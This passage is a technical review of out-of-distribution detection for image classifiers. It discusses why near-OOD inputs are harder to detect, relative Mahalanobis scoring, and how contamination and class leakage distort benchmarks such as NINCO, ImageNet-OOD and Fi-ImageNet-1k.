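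On ImageNet-1k, methods that do better on near-OOD sets tend to do better on far-OOD sets too, but near-OOD scores have risen more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because earlier researchers mostly used far-OOD sets to design and test their methods.

### Image statistics and object features

Far-OOD images often differ from the ID data in ways that have little to do with objects. MNIST images are mostly black and have no colour, so a few small patches are enough to distinguish them from photographs. Early layers of an image network respond to local patterns such as edges and colours. MDSEns includes distances from these layers, which probably explains its success on MNIST. Early layers help much less with CIFAR-100, because its pictures come from the same source as CIFAR-10 and have similar colours, edges and blur. They also help little with Places365, whose scenes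 are unfamiliar but have the local patterns of ordinary photographs.

Detecting near-OOD inputs requires features that distinguish known objects from similar unknown ones, and the classifier may not have learned them. Training rewards only features that separate the known classes from each other, which is why dogs were detected at close to chance in the three-class experiment by Li and colleagues.

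Li and colleagues also looked for this problem in four larger networks trained on ImageNet-1k. They trained a linear classifier on each network's last-layer features to separate ID from OOD images, using labelled examples of both. An ordinary detector has no such examples, so they call this classifier an "oracle" and use it to estimate the best result any feature-based detector could achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, a dataset meant to isolate semantic shift, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

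Experiments that change the training images indirectly support this explanation. AugMix trains a classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, which makes superficial patterns less useful for predicting the class. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1k from 78.2% to 82.2%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 95.7% to 96.1%. They suggest that varied training images push the network towards features of the object itself. However, the far-OOD score had little room to rise, and some other alterations barely changed the near-OOD score.

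The OOD signal also grew with distance when Park and colleagues measured the curvature of a network's loss, which indicates how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the network's parameters. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature in any direction was 6.1 times as high for near-OOD images as for ID images, and 16.9 times as high for far-OOD images. For CIFAR-100, the ratios were 2.2 and 7.4, but the total curvature over all directions hardly differed between the near and far sets.

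### Directions shared by all classes

Sometimes the network has learned useful features, but the score gives them too little weight. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced the weakness of the plain Mahalanobis score on near-OOD data to this problem. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class $c$ is a sum over independent directions in feature space:

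$$M_c(x)=\sum_d \frac{\ell_d^2}{\lambda_d}.$$

Here $\ell_d$ is how far the image's features lie from the class mean in direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features around their class means in that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther away than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD images had similar distances. Those directions made up a large part of the sum, and their variation obscured the difference found in the first 120.

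This effect can be strong. Suppose, for example, that the features follow normal distributions and that OOD images have twice the ID variance in ten directions. A score that uses only those ten directions has an AUROC of about 0.86. If the score also uses 600 directions in which ID and OOD images have the same distribution, its AUROC falls to about 0.58.

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance, which ignores the classes. Let $\hat\mu_0$ be the mean of all training features and $\hat\Sigma_0$ their covariance around that single mean. Then

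$$M_0(x)=(f(x)-\hat\mu_0)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(f(x)-\hat\mu_0),\qquad S_{\text{RMaha}}(x)=\max_c\; -\big(M_c(x)-M_0(x)\big).$$

A direction in which all classes have the same mean contributes equally to the two distances, so it cancels out of the score. Directions in which the class means differ remain. The method doesn't require OOD data, retraining or choosing how many directions to keep.

In OpenOOD v1.5, the relative score improves on the plain score for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but more for near-OOD. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, AUROC rises from 58.7% to 80.2% for near-OOD images and from 69.4% to 82.9% for far-OOD images. This fits the explanation, because the useful difference is smaller for near-OOD images and so easier to obscure.

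The benefit depends on the network, as the results of Ren and colleagues for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 show. ViT is a Vision Transformer that first learned from ImageNet-21k, a collection with about 21,000 categories:

| Network | Plain AUROC | Relative AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained only on CIFAR-100 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| ViT, before training on CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| ViT, after training on CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% |

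Ren and colleagues suggest that further training on CIFAR-100 removes most of the unhelpful directions, so the subtraction has little left to correct. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, however, the relative score still led by 72.0% to 55.9% after the corresponding training.

Later researchers have tried to correct the covariance matrix itself. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts it dynamically and reports that this raises the plain score's average near-OOD AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% on OpenOOD benchmarks. The adjustment also improves the relative score, so the subtraction does not remove the whole problem.

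### Higher likelihood for a far dataset

A far-OOD set can also be hard to detect, and the best-known example is SVHN when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution set. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images, and some kinds can also compute the likelihood of a new image, which is the probability density the model assigns to it. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave SVHN images higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. A detector that flagged low-likelihood images as OOD would therefore have done worse than chance on a standard far-OOD set.

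An image can have high density under the ID distribution without being typical of it. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Suppose the values in ID images are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, while those in OOD images have mean 0 and variance 1/4. The OOD images lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their average log-likelihood under the exact ID distribution is higher by 1,152. But ID images almost never lie that close to the centre, because their squared values add up to about 3,072, compared with an average of 768 for OOD images. SVHN resembles the OOD set in this example because its pixel values have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less.

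A more accurate generative model would not necessarily solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is OOD depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a model of the ID data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which each data point is a single number. ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the ID mean at a very large negative number fits the data terribly but reaches about 0.92, because it ranks smaller numbers as more in-distribution.

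Li and colleagues found the same conflict in image features. They took a model of ImageNet features equivalent to the one behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance estimates with a matrix that weights every direction equally. OOD detection steadily improved as the model's fit to the ID data got worse. Even a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, did very badly at OOD detection when they used its training loss as the score.

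The relative Mahalanobis score partly addresses this problem. It in effect compares two likelihoods, one from a model of a single class and one from a model of all the training data. The second model is a rough substitute for the missing OOD distribution. Ren and colleagues took the idea from earlier work that compared two generative models in the same way.

### Pretraining on ImageNet-21k

If near-OOD detection fails because a classifier has learned too few features, training on more varied images should help. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tested this with networks pretrained to classify ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%. A Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score reached 95.5%, and a version with added convolutional layers reached 96.2%.

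Architecture contributed to the improvement as well as pretraining. BiT, a convolutional network also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, reached 81.7%, which was below the earlier record. A larger BiT reached only 90.1%, even though it classified CIFAR-100 slightly more accurately than the plain Vision Transformer.

The labels in the pretraining data also mattered. Fort and colleagues tested a Vision Transformer pretrained without labels, which reached an AUROC of 88.8% and a CIFAR-100 accuracy of 89.0%. They compared it with a version pretrained with labels, whose fine-tuning they stopped early at a similar accuracy of 88.7%. That version reached an AUROC of 93.1%. The difference in AUROC, about four points, is a rough estimate of what the labels added.

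The result also varied between runs. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the experiment five times with the plain Vision Transformer. The best run reached 95.2%, close to the original figure, but the average was 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. In the easier direction, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the average was 98.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Pretraining may still help a great deal in the harder direction, but a single score of 96% makes the result look more reliable than it is.

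Fort and colleagues also tested themselves on 3,780 images drawn at random from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They selected the images that showed one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which gave an AUROC of 95.9%. The networks' similar score of 96% came from a different task, with 100 known classes instead of the ten that the researchers had to remember. When CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset, as in the human test, the best network scored 98.5%. The researchers also made a yes-or-no choice for each image, whereas a detector can raise its AUROC by ranking doubtful images between clear ones. Fort and colleagues say that other people may be able to do better than they did.

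With pretraining, near-OOD sets were no longer always harder to detect than far-OOD sets. The best network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 96.2% against CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set, and 94.0% against Places365, which OpenOOD classifies as far-OOD. Textures was the easiest set, at 99.0%.

### Classes that were already in the pretraining data

ImageNet-21k has many categories of airplanes, cats, dogs and trucks, so a network pretrained on it has already learned to recognise the objects in CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 classes are OOD only in the sense that they are missing from the final list of labels. This leakage could raise the score without making the network any better at recognising classes it has never seen.

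The results of Fort and colleagues cannot show how much of the improvement comes from leakage. The smaller BiT was pretrained on the same categories and still did poorly, so exposure to a class is not enough for a good score. The network pretrained without labels beat the earlier record by almost four points, but its pretraining images still included trucks. Ruling out leakage requires OOD classes that are missing from the pretraining data.

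Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced the Species dataset in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. It contains more than 700,000 images of over 1,000 species that are not among the ImageNet-21k categories, so it can test a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k with classes for which the network had no labels. The network may still have seen some of these species during pretraining, since a photograph filed under a broad category could show one of them. OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet-1k includes SSB-hard, which takes its categories from ImageNet-21k and is therefore not an unseen-class test for networks pretrained on that collection.

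This approach requires a list of what the pretraining data contain, and many newer models have no public list. OpenAI trained CLIP, a vision-language model, to match images with captions using 400 million pairs from the internet. OpenAI has not released the pairs, so outsiders can't confirm that a given common object was absent. With so many pairs, it is safer to assume that they include nearly every class in the usual benchmarks.

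A model that has encountered a class can still be poor at detecting it as OOD. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes and used its highest class probability as the score, which gave an AUROC of 69.5% against CIFAR-10. When they added the names of the CIFAR-10 classes as alternatives, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. CLIP could recognise the CIFAR-10 objects in both cases, but the first score could not reflect this because it covered only the CIFAR-100 names. The second score required the researchers to know in advance which OOD classes would appear.

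Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit on ImageNet-1k. CLIP, used without further training, did substantially better than an ordinary supervised classifier on the far sets, but the comparison on the near sets was inconclusive. DINOv2, pretrained on a large image collection without labels, did better than the supervised classifier on both. Neither result shows whether the gains came from better features or from earlier exposure to the test classes.

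For language models the problem is at least as serious, because most leading developers don't disclose their training text. CLINC, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues used, tests whether a system detects user requests outside its known categories. It has been public since 2019, so a newer language model may have been trained on the test questions and their labels. Questions written after the model's training ended would prevent this, but its training text could still cover the same topics.

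A benchmark can still be useful when the model is pretrained. If OOD means outside the classifier's labels, a car is OOD for an animal classifier even if the network saw cars during pretraining. A high score then means that the system can reject cars, but doesn't show how it would respond to an object that was missing from all its training data.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores and larger networks cannot fully solve these problems. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but an input from the same distribution can also have an uncertain label or unusual features.

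A classifier can be uncertain about ID images. Some ImageNet photographs, for example, contain several objects, so more than one label is correct. The detectors' AUROC for separating these photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. A classifier can also be confident about an OOD image. All the uncertainty scores performed at about chance on the "striped" class of Textures, although Textures is a far-OOD set for ImageNet-1k. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, these scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 ImageNet models.

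It is hard to choose which features a feature-based score should use. Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD set, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD gave worse results on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody can choose the right directions without knowing what kind of OOD image will appear. The relative Mahalanobis score removes some unhelpful directions, but it uses only ID data, so it can't tailor the directions to the OOD images either.

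They also reject the usual remedies:

- **Combining scores:** Hybrids of feature and uncertainty scores did not consistently beat the separate scores, and they cannot help when ID and OOD images have the same features.
- **Adding an "unknown" class:** Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice.
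- **Outlier exposure:** This improved detection on most semantic-shift benchmarks but not on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points on images of known classes with a changed appearance.
- **Larger networks:** Even for a very large DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than five points below perfect.

No detector can answer the user's question directly, because the ratio in Bayes' rule includes the distribution of OOD inputs, which is unknown in most applications. Li and colleagues rely on this fact themselves when they object to generative models and to the "unknown" class. Any practical detector must therefore use a substitute, and should be judged by how well that substitute works on the inputs the system is likely to receive. LogitNorm's AUROC of 92.3% on the CIFAR-10 near sets is far from perfect, but the method could still help decide which images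 a person should check.

The alternative question can also be what matters to the user. If a photograph contains both a dog and a bicycle, a single label may mislead, so it is reasonable to send the image to a person even though it is ID. One of the paper's language examples has a similar weakness. The researchers trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another and counted a different collection, SNLI, as OOD. The model's uncertainty almost never separated the two collections. But SNLI uses the same task and three labels, so in the loose sense of "in-distribution", the detector was right not to flag it.

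The oracle also doesn't set a firm limit on detection, although Li and colleagues call its mistakes "irreducible error", because it is a linear classifier on features from one layer. A detector with a curved boundary might separate images that a linear classifier cannot, and earlier layers may contain information that the last layer has lost. The MDSEns results show that earlier layers can be useful on MNIST, but they don't show this for near-OOD images.

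These replies support using detectors as tools, but they do not answer the main criticism, which is that a good score on several OOD sets does not guarantee a good score on another. The large differences between MNIST and Places365 show this. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, and this is the strongest evidence that the remaining errors can be reduced. It is also the evidence most vulnerable to leakage, because broader pretraining leaves fewer classes that can safely be treated as unseen in a benchmark.

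## Finding contamination and leakage in a benchmark

Flaws in a benchmark can lower a detector's score. Contamination means that some images are in the wrong set. For example, if an image labeled "unknown" shows a known object, a detector that accepts it loses points for a correct decision. Leakage means that the model or the detector has already learned from a class labeled unknown. Overlap between held-out and normal classes can distort scores even when every image is in the right set.

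| Fault | Symptom | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known objects in the OOD set | Good classifiers seem to accept many OOD images | Inspect a random sample | Remove the images by hand |
| Unknown objects in the ID test set | Detectors lose points for rejecting "ID" images | Relabel the ID test set | Take the images out of the ID set |
| A training class labelled OOD | AUROC near or below 0.5 for a class the network knows well | Compare detectors with a supervised classifier | Retrain without the class |
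| A held-out class that overlaps the normal ones | AUROC above 0.5 for some held-out classes and below it for others | Measure how mixed the classes are | Use better features, or report the overlap |

### Known objects in the OOD set

ImageNet-1k covers so many everyday things that a photograph taken for another purpose often contains one of them. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each commonly used OOD set. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and left unclear images out of the count.

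| OOD set for ImageNet-1k | Share of images with a known object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

With samples of this size, the sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way.

Some of the images come from classes that should have been left out of the OOD set because they overlap with in-distribution classes. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1k has "hay". Species excludes categories named in ImageNet-21k, but its largest group, fungi, mostly coincides with the ImageNet-1k class "mushroom". Bitterwolf and colleagues call this categorical contamination. Incidental contamination is harder to find because it doesn't show up in the labels. A picture of the sky may include a plane, and the stripes in a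 Textures image may belong to a zebra.

Contamination lowers the scores of good detectors most. Suppose 57 of 100 "OOD" images contain a known object. Detector A recognises most of these objects and accepts 51 of the 57 images, but only 4 of the 43 that are really OOD. Detector B accepts 23 of the 57 and 17 of the 43. The measured false positive rate is 55% for A and 40% for B. On the images that are really OOD, the rates are 9% for A and 40% for B, so the benchmark ranks the two detectors in the wrong order.

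Bitterwolf and colleagues found, for example, a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background. A Vision Transformer recognised the oranges and gave a confident prediction, which counted as an error, while a weaker network guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image. Removing the contaminated images from their Species sample lowered the Vision Transformer's FPR@95 by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, so contamination had hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent false positives on Species contained known objects.

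Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, repeated the comparison with EVA-02, a more recent classifier, using the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. On the full datasets, SSB-easy and SSB-hard seemed about equally difficult, with FPR@95 values of 30.0% and 33.1%. On the cleaned samples, the values were 7.3% and 24.0%. SSB-easy was the easier set, but the full datasets hid this because more than half of SSB-easy's images contained known objects. Zhang and colleagues chose OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet-1k by difficulty. That group includes SSB-hard, and contamination accounts for part of SSB-hard's difficulty.

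The CIFAR benchmarks had a smaller version of the problem. For the first version of OpenOOD, Yang and colleagues left out 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet test images (12%) because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, and 2,502 (25%) because they overlapped with CIFAR-100. They also left out 1,305 of about 36,500 Places365 images. If the overlapping Tiny ImageNet images had stayed in and scored like ordinary CIFAR images, even a detector that perfectly separated the rest could not have exceeded an AUROC of about 94% for CIFAR-10 or 87% for CIFAR-100.

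### Cleaning by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and challenging OOD set automatically, because an automatic filter would have to distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones, which is the task the dataset is meant to test. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by inspecting every image themselves. It has 64 classes, 35 of them taken from the Species dataset.

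They first decided whether a class could be OOD, using dictionary definitions, Wikipedia and the species classification on iNaturalist. They read the ImageNet-1k labels as broadly as possible. For example, the label for the orangutan class includes the scientific name of the Bornean species but also plain "orangutan", so they treated Sumatran orangutans as ID too. They then checked each image for objects from ImageNet-1k classes. As a reminder, they displayed a Vision Transformer's five most likely classes beside the image. They removed any image that partly showed such an object, any doubtful image, and any image that did not show the OOD class itself, such as a photograph of animal tracks. Although they examined each image themselves, seeing the predictions could have made them more likely to miss objects that the network also missed.

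Some classes remained hard after the contamination was removed. One of the best combinations that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, a pretrained Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the known class "sea lion", and 84% of the donuts, which resemble bagels. Results varied so much between classes that they recommend reporting all 64 false positive rates as well as the mean.

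"In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation" also supplies 17 sets of artificial images, such as the plain black or grey ones a broken camera could produce. It suggests that a detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images as in-distribution. Some detectors that did well on photographs did badly on these sets. With one convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all.

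NINCO's photographs come from several collections, so they may differ from ImageNet in style as well as content. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to avoid this by selecting from ImageNet-21k, whose images came from the same collection process as ImageNet-1k. Their dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. They narrowed down the candidate classes in several steps:

1. They removed the ImageNet-1k classes and every class above or below them in WordNet, the dictionary of word relations behind the ImageNet labels. "Frozen dessert" went because it includes ice cream.
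2. They removed all living things, because WordNet mixes biological and everyday categories. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for example, but WordNet does not link the two.
3. They removed classes that a network might reasonably treat as variants of a known one. If a classifier has learned only dogs and vehicles, it may in effect separate animals from vehicles, and a cat is then a new kind of "animal".
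4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. This excluded violas, which look like violins, and aqualungs, which usually appear on scuba divers.

A final six-hour review of ImageNet-OOD removed mislabelled images. One person working alone would have had to check about 1.5 images per second, which leaves little time to look for objects in the background. NINCO's image-by-image inspection gives more protection against incidental contamination. ImageNet-OOD is larger and closer to ImageNet-1k in origin, but it cannot test whether a detector notices an unfamiliar animal.

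The common origin changed the results. These are average AUROCs over 13 networks:

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |

Max-Logit uses the largest class output before the softmax. All three newer detectors beat MSP by more than three points on OpenImage-O, but the largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD is 0.7 points. The two datasets also have different classes, so this comparison alone can't show that the newer detectors were responding to the source of the images.

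A second experiment, using an untrained network with random weights, gives more direct evidence. Such a network has learned no distribution, so a sound detector should score about 0.5 on any OOD set. But the detectors still separated artificially blurred images from ordinary ImageNet images, and ranked noisy images as more in-distribution than the originals. On ImageNet-OOD they scored about 0.5. The detectors therefore respond to blur and noise even when the network has learned nothing, and ImageNet-OOD contains few such cues.

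### Unknown objects in the ID test set

Most ImageNet benchmarks use the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images, with their original labels, as the ID test set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of these images in a project called ReImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Such estimates depend heavily on the method. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports a label error of about 20% for one earlier study of the same images, while Rozumnyi and colleagues report about 6% for that same study.

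Unknown objects on the ID side also penalise a good detector, because rejecting them counts as a mistake. They affect the threshold for FPR@95 too. If 3.3% of the ID images are really OOD and the detector gives them the lowest scores, they make up most of the 5% of ID images that it may reject. The threshold is then low enough to accept about 98% of the real ID images, which also lets in more OOD images.

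Rozumnyi and colleagues turned these labelling errors into an OOD set of their own, Fi-ImageNet-1k. They started with 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet had not assigned to any class. ReImageNet's annotators had marked 474 of them as showing no ImageNet-1k class and 2,123 as uncertain. For each image, the new annotators saw the original label, a description by the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, and two lists of known classes that might fit. One list came from a vision-language model, and the other from earlier annotators' corrections. The annotation had three stages:

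1. Two people independently judged whether the image was OOD, ID or ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name what it showed and find no known object anywhere in it.
2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third person joined them. An image on which all three could not agree became ambiguous.

They confirmed 655 images as OOD, covering 522 different concepts. Another 962 showed a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images marked as having no known class, 197 contained one. These results suggest that ReImageNet's 3.8% is too high. The 655 confirmed images are 1.3% of the validation set, and counting every ambiguous image as OOD would raise the share to 3.3%.

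To repair the ID test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the OOD and ambiguous images, leaving 48,365. They then tested EVA-02 on Fi-ImageNet-1k and on the two hand-cleaned datasets, again with the best of 21 detectors for each measure:

| OOD set | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The small size of Fi-ImageNet-1k does not explain the gap, because the standard error of its FPR@95 is only about 1.9 points. None of the other classifiers tested did much better, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%.

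Vision-language models did better when they were given names for possible unknown classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to list 20 similar-looking categories for each known class, and gave these names to SigLIP 2. Its FPR@95 fell from 71.8% to 51.3%. With the correct names of the 522 concepts, it fell to 6.0%, so the model's features could distinguish most of these images, but only with names that nobody would have in advance.

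#### Why the images come from inside the validation set

The images in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same search, selection and processing as the ID images, so a detector gets little help from differences in resolution, compression or framing. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some differences may remain. For example, a blurry photograph may be more likely to be mislabeled.

Choosing images from labelling errors also creates a bias, because someone once mistook each image for a known class. In 358 of the 655 images, the object is closely related to that class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Animals make up 58% of the set. The FPR@95 of 65% is therefore a rate for look-alikes, and a detector would probably accept a smaller share of unknown objects chosen at random.

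Close relatives don't fully explain the difficulty. On the remaining 297 images, eight vision-language models using a simple detector based on class names had an average FPR@95 of 75.6%, compared with 60.9% on NINCO. But those images also looked enough like a known class to get its label, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool". We can't tell from these results how much of the difficulty comes from the resemblance and how much from the shared origin.

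The training labels may contain the same mistakes. If the training set has Denison barbs, a kind of fish, labelled "electric ray", the classifier has learned to call them that, and accepting another one would be consistent with its training. Volkov and colleagues did not relabel the training set. *Flaws of ImageNet* mentions an earlier check in which about 90% of training labels agreed with the predictions of a network trained on the other images. That agreement can't rule out a repeated mistake, because a network trained on the mistake would predict it again.

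Whether these images are in-distribution depends on the definition. They are OOD in the loose sense because they show none of the 1,000 classes, but ID in the strict sense because they came from the same process as the reference dataset.

### A training class labelled OOD

A researcher who wants a difficult near-OOD test might label one of the training classes OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes how this happened in a benchmark of scanned documents. The "unknown" class was memos, but the network had learned to classify memos, and the detector's reference data also included them.

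The detector under test switched off parts of the network, measured how the network's representation of a document changed, and compared these changes with those for ID training documents. Balachandran also ran the Mahalanobis and KNN scores, and trained a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate memos from the other documents. This classifier, like the oracle Li and colleagues used, shows only whether the two groups can be separated.

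| AUROC | Perturbation detector | Mahalanobis | KNN | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memos in the training data | 0.326 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos removed and network retrained | 0.911 | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |

The training data contained memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar, even though the result in the first row looks like a failure. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same class got an ordinary near-OOD score.

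The score apparently fell below 0.5 because memos were very typical documents. Suppose a detector uses one fixed score and all training classes are the same size. For any two classes, the probability that an image from the first outscores an image from the second and the probability of the reverse add up to 1. If each class in turn is labeled OOD and compared with the rest, the AUROCs must therefore average exactly 0.5, with classes that look more typical than the others below 0.5 and unusual classes above it.

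#### The leakage fingerprint

Balachandran turned the pattern in the first row into a test called the leakage fingerprint. It flags an OOD class if the supervised classifier has an AUROC of at least 0.95 and the better of Mahalanobis and KNN is below 0.65. The reasoning is that a network separates its training classes almost perfectly, while a detector fitted on those classes scores them all as normal. A truly new class can be just as hard for the detectors, but then the supervised classifier usually does worse too. For example, on newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the supervised classifier reached only 0.88.

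To validate the test, Balachandran created 20 cases with deliberate leakage and 32 without, using two network designs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fingerprint flagged 18 of the 20 leaked cases (its sensitivity) and passed 31 of the 32 clean ones (its specificity). The 52 cases come from only four trained networks, so these rates are less certain than they would be with 52 independent cases. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity would run from 70% to 97%.

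Both missed cases, one with each network design, involved CIFAR-10's cats. Cats are unusual enough among the CIFAR-10 classes that the detectors scored about 0.76 to 0.78 even with cats in their reference data.

The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The supervised classifier reached 0.953 and the better detector 0.635, so the case just met both conditions. No data had leaked, but CIFAR-100's detailed classes overlap substantially with CIFAR-10's broad ones, so the detector gave CIFAR-10 images scores similar to those of in-distribution images. A Vision Transformer on the same pair scored 0.919 and was not flagged.

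Balachandran then applied the fingerprint to 24 standard pairs, each combining one of the four trained networks with an OOD dataset. It flagged only that same ResNet-50 pair, which suggests that the usual practice of taking OOD images from another dataset avoids this fault. The evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests, because 12 of the 24 had already served as clean cases in the validation.

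The fingerprint also depends on which features it uses. Balachandran recommends features from the network's last layer before the class outputs. With these, the test flagged the original memo leak in only two of five training runs. The leak was obvious only in the perturbation detector's own measurements.

#### Refitting the detector and retraining the network

A second check is to refit the detector without the suspect class, leaving the network unchanged. In the 20 leaked cases, the better detector scored between 0.25 and 0.78 before refitting and between 0.81 and 1.00 afterward, when the fingerprint test flagged none of them. This confirms that the detector's reference data caused the low scores. But a researcher who can identify which reference examples belong to the suspect class already knows about the leak, so the refit mainly measures how much the leak lowered the scores.

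Refitting doesn't repair the benchmark, because the network has still trained on the class. Its features separate that class from the others more clearly than they would separate a new one, so the refitted score is probably too high. Leakage can therefore make a class harder to detect, if examples of it are in the detector's reference data, or easier, if they are only in the network's training data. A fair score requires removing the class from both and retraining, as Balachandran did with the memos. The simplest precaution is to publish the list of classes and files used at each step.

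### Held-out classes that overlap the normal ones

Even without leakage, a held-out class can overlap the normal classes so much that the test has no clear answer. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that split a single dataset by class. They held out each class in turn, fitted detectors to the other classes without labels, and measured how well the detectors picked out the held-out class.

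Their check is called neighbourhood class leakage. Despite the name, it measures overlap and has nothing to do with training data that leaked. For each image $i$, it takes the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ nearest images in the chosen feature space and computes the share with a different label:

$$\ell_k(i)=\frac{\left|\{\,j\in N_k(i) : y_j\neq y_i\,\}\right|}{k},\qquad L_k=\frac{\ell_k(1)+\dots+\ell_k(m)}{m}.$$

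The numerator of $\ell_k(i)$ is the number of neighbours whose label $y_j$ differs from image $i$'s label $y_i$, and $L_k$ is the average of $\ell_k(i)$ over all $m$ images.

Suppose each image has a single feature. Four cats lie at 0, 1, 2 and 7, and four dogs at 6, 9, 10 and 12. With $k=2$, the nearest neighbours are:

| Image | Two nearest neighbours | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Cat at 0 | Cats at 1 and 2 | 0 |
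| Cat at 1 | Cats at 0 and 2 | 0 |
| Cat at 2 | Cats at 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Cat at 7 | Dogs at 6 and 9 | 1 |
| Dog at 6 | Cat at 7, dog at 9 | 0.5 |
| Dog at 9 | Dog at 10, cat at 7 | 0.5 |
| Dog at 10 | Dogs at 9 and 12 | 0 |
| Dog at 12 | Dogs at 10 and 9 | 0 |

The average is 2/8, or 0.25. If the detector had been trained only on dogs, it would easily flag the cats at 0, 1 and 2. The cat at 7 would look more normal than the dog at 12, which is farther from its nearest neighbour.

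Ascárate and colleagues compared this measure with two warning signs. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 0.5. Direction instability is 1 minus the share of classes on the more common side of 0.5. Classes whose AUROC is within 0.05 of 0.5 count for neither side. A direction instability of 0.5 or more means neither direction of the score works for most classes. The results are averages over three detectors. "Compressed" features come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise and reconstruct images without labels.

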